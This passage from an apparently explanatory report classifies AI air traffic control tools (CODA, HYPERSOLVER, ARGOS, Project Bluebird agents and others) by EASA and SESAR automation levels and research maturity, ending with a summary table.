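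CODA is closer to what EASA means by collaboration. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes an assistant whose tasks pass dynamically between controller and machine to anticipate problems. This suggests level 2B, but CODA would be 2A if its designers fixed in advance which tasks pass to the assistant and when. CODA was at TRL 2, an early stage of research.

In HYPERSOLVER, which ENAC (2025) tested in simulations in June 2025, dynamic allocation means that AI assigns flights to controllers and reassigns them as traffic changes. This moves work between people, so the feature alone does not make the system 2B. The allocation function is 1B if the room supervisor, its main user, approves each change and staff carry it out. It is closer to 2B if the system makes changes by itself and the supervisor steps in only when necessary.

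### Automatic handling of simple flights

No European provider is known to have a system in service or shadow operation that controls simple flights by itself. The nearest case is ARGOS, planned for EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC). EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes it as the centre's vision of its next control system and contrasts it with current aids, which only detect conflicts.

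According to an undated presentation by MUAC, its goal is fully automated separation in "basic traffic", with automated support for controllers when traffic is complex. The idea began with the hours between one and three in the morning, when a machine might be able to do the work alone. An experimental mode sends flights directly to their sector exit point, climbs them as soon as possible and descends them as late as possible, unless this would cause a conflict. It also adds random delays, presumably to imitate the time pilots take to respond.

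MUAC does not state an EASA level for this mode. These rules can work without machine learning, so Issue 02 would probably not apply. On SESAR's scale, the mode would be level 3 if a controller supervised it and level 4 if it alerted a controller only when supervision was needed.

EASA's levels could still become relevant if a learned model decided which flights counted as basic. That decision is critical because a basic flight can become complex within minutes when a storm develops or another aircraft changes altitude. MUAC was studying how to distinguish basic from complex traffic. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes two ways of reaching full automation. One starts with tools that speed up human decisions and are developed with their users, and the other starts with highly automated decisions that operators only monitor.

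Britain's Project Bluebird has trained AI agents to control simulated en-route traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that the agents are close to human proficiency in routine scenarios, but that certified use remains "a significant long-term challenge". *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes tests of such agents within a regulated assessment framework and cites the CAA's training objectives for controllers. Criteria like these are a sensible starting point because regulators already know how to judge the skills they describe. But a person who passes an exam can usually cope with slightly different traffic, while a learned agent may fail in ways examiners would not think to test.

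US lawmakers want the Federal Aviation Administration to halt its SMART pilot project around Washington, which makes more limited use of AI, although the transport secretary says controllers remain responsible, according to the German article *FAA soll KI-Pilotprojekt für Fluglotsen in Washington aussetzen*.

### The tools by level and maturity

The second column of the table below gives only published levels. The entries in the third and fourth columns come from applying the definitions to what is known of each design, assuming that the tool uses machine learning unless otherwise noted.

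| Tool | Published EASA level and its source | EASA level by definition | SESAR level by definition | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL climb-rate predictor | 1A, EASA | 1A | 0 | Delivered as software; use in service unclear |
| EUROCONTROL spacing tool | 1B, EASA | 1B | 1 | Learned version not known to be in service |
| SafeTeam en-route assistant | None | 1A, or 1B if it suggests interventions | 0 or 1 | Shadow environment |
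| JARVIS conflict adviser | None known | 1B | 1 | Simulation; target TRL 4 |
| TADA arrival assistant | None known | 1B if it only advises | 1 | Final validation due after April 2026 |
| ISA runway-sequencing assistant | 2A, researchers | 1B, or 2A in case of doubt | 1, though the researchers chose 2 | Simulation; TRL 5 completed |
| HYPERSOLVER flight allocation | None known | 1B to 2B, depending on the supervisor's role | 1 to 3 | Simulation |
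| ASTAIR taxiing automation | None known | 2A or 2B | 2 or 3 | Simulation; exploratory research |
| CODA adaptive assistant | None known | 2B if the division of work is flexible | 3 | TRL 2 |
| ARGOS automatic mode | None known | None if it uses only conventional rules | 3 or 4 | Experimental |
| HAIKU drone and air taxi coordinator | 3A, developers | 3A as planned; no AI built | 4 | TRL 2 |
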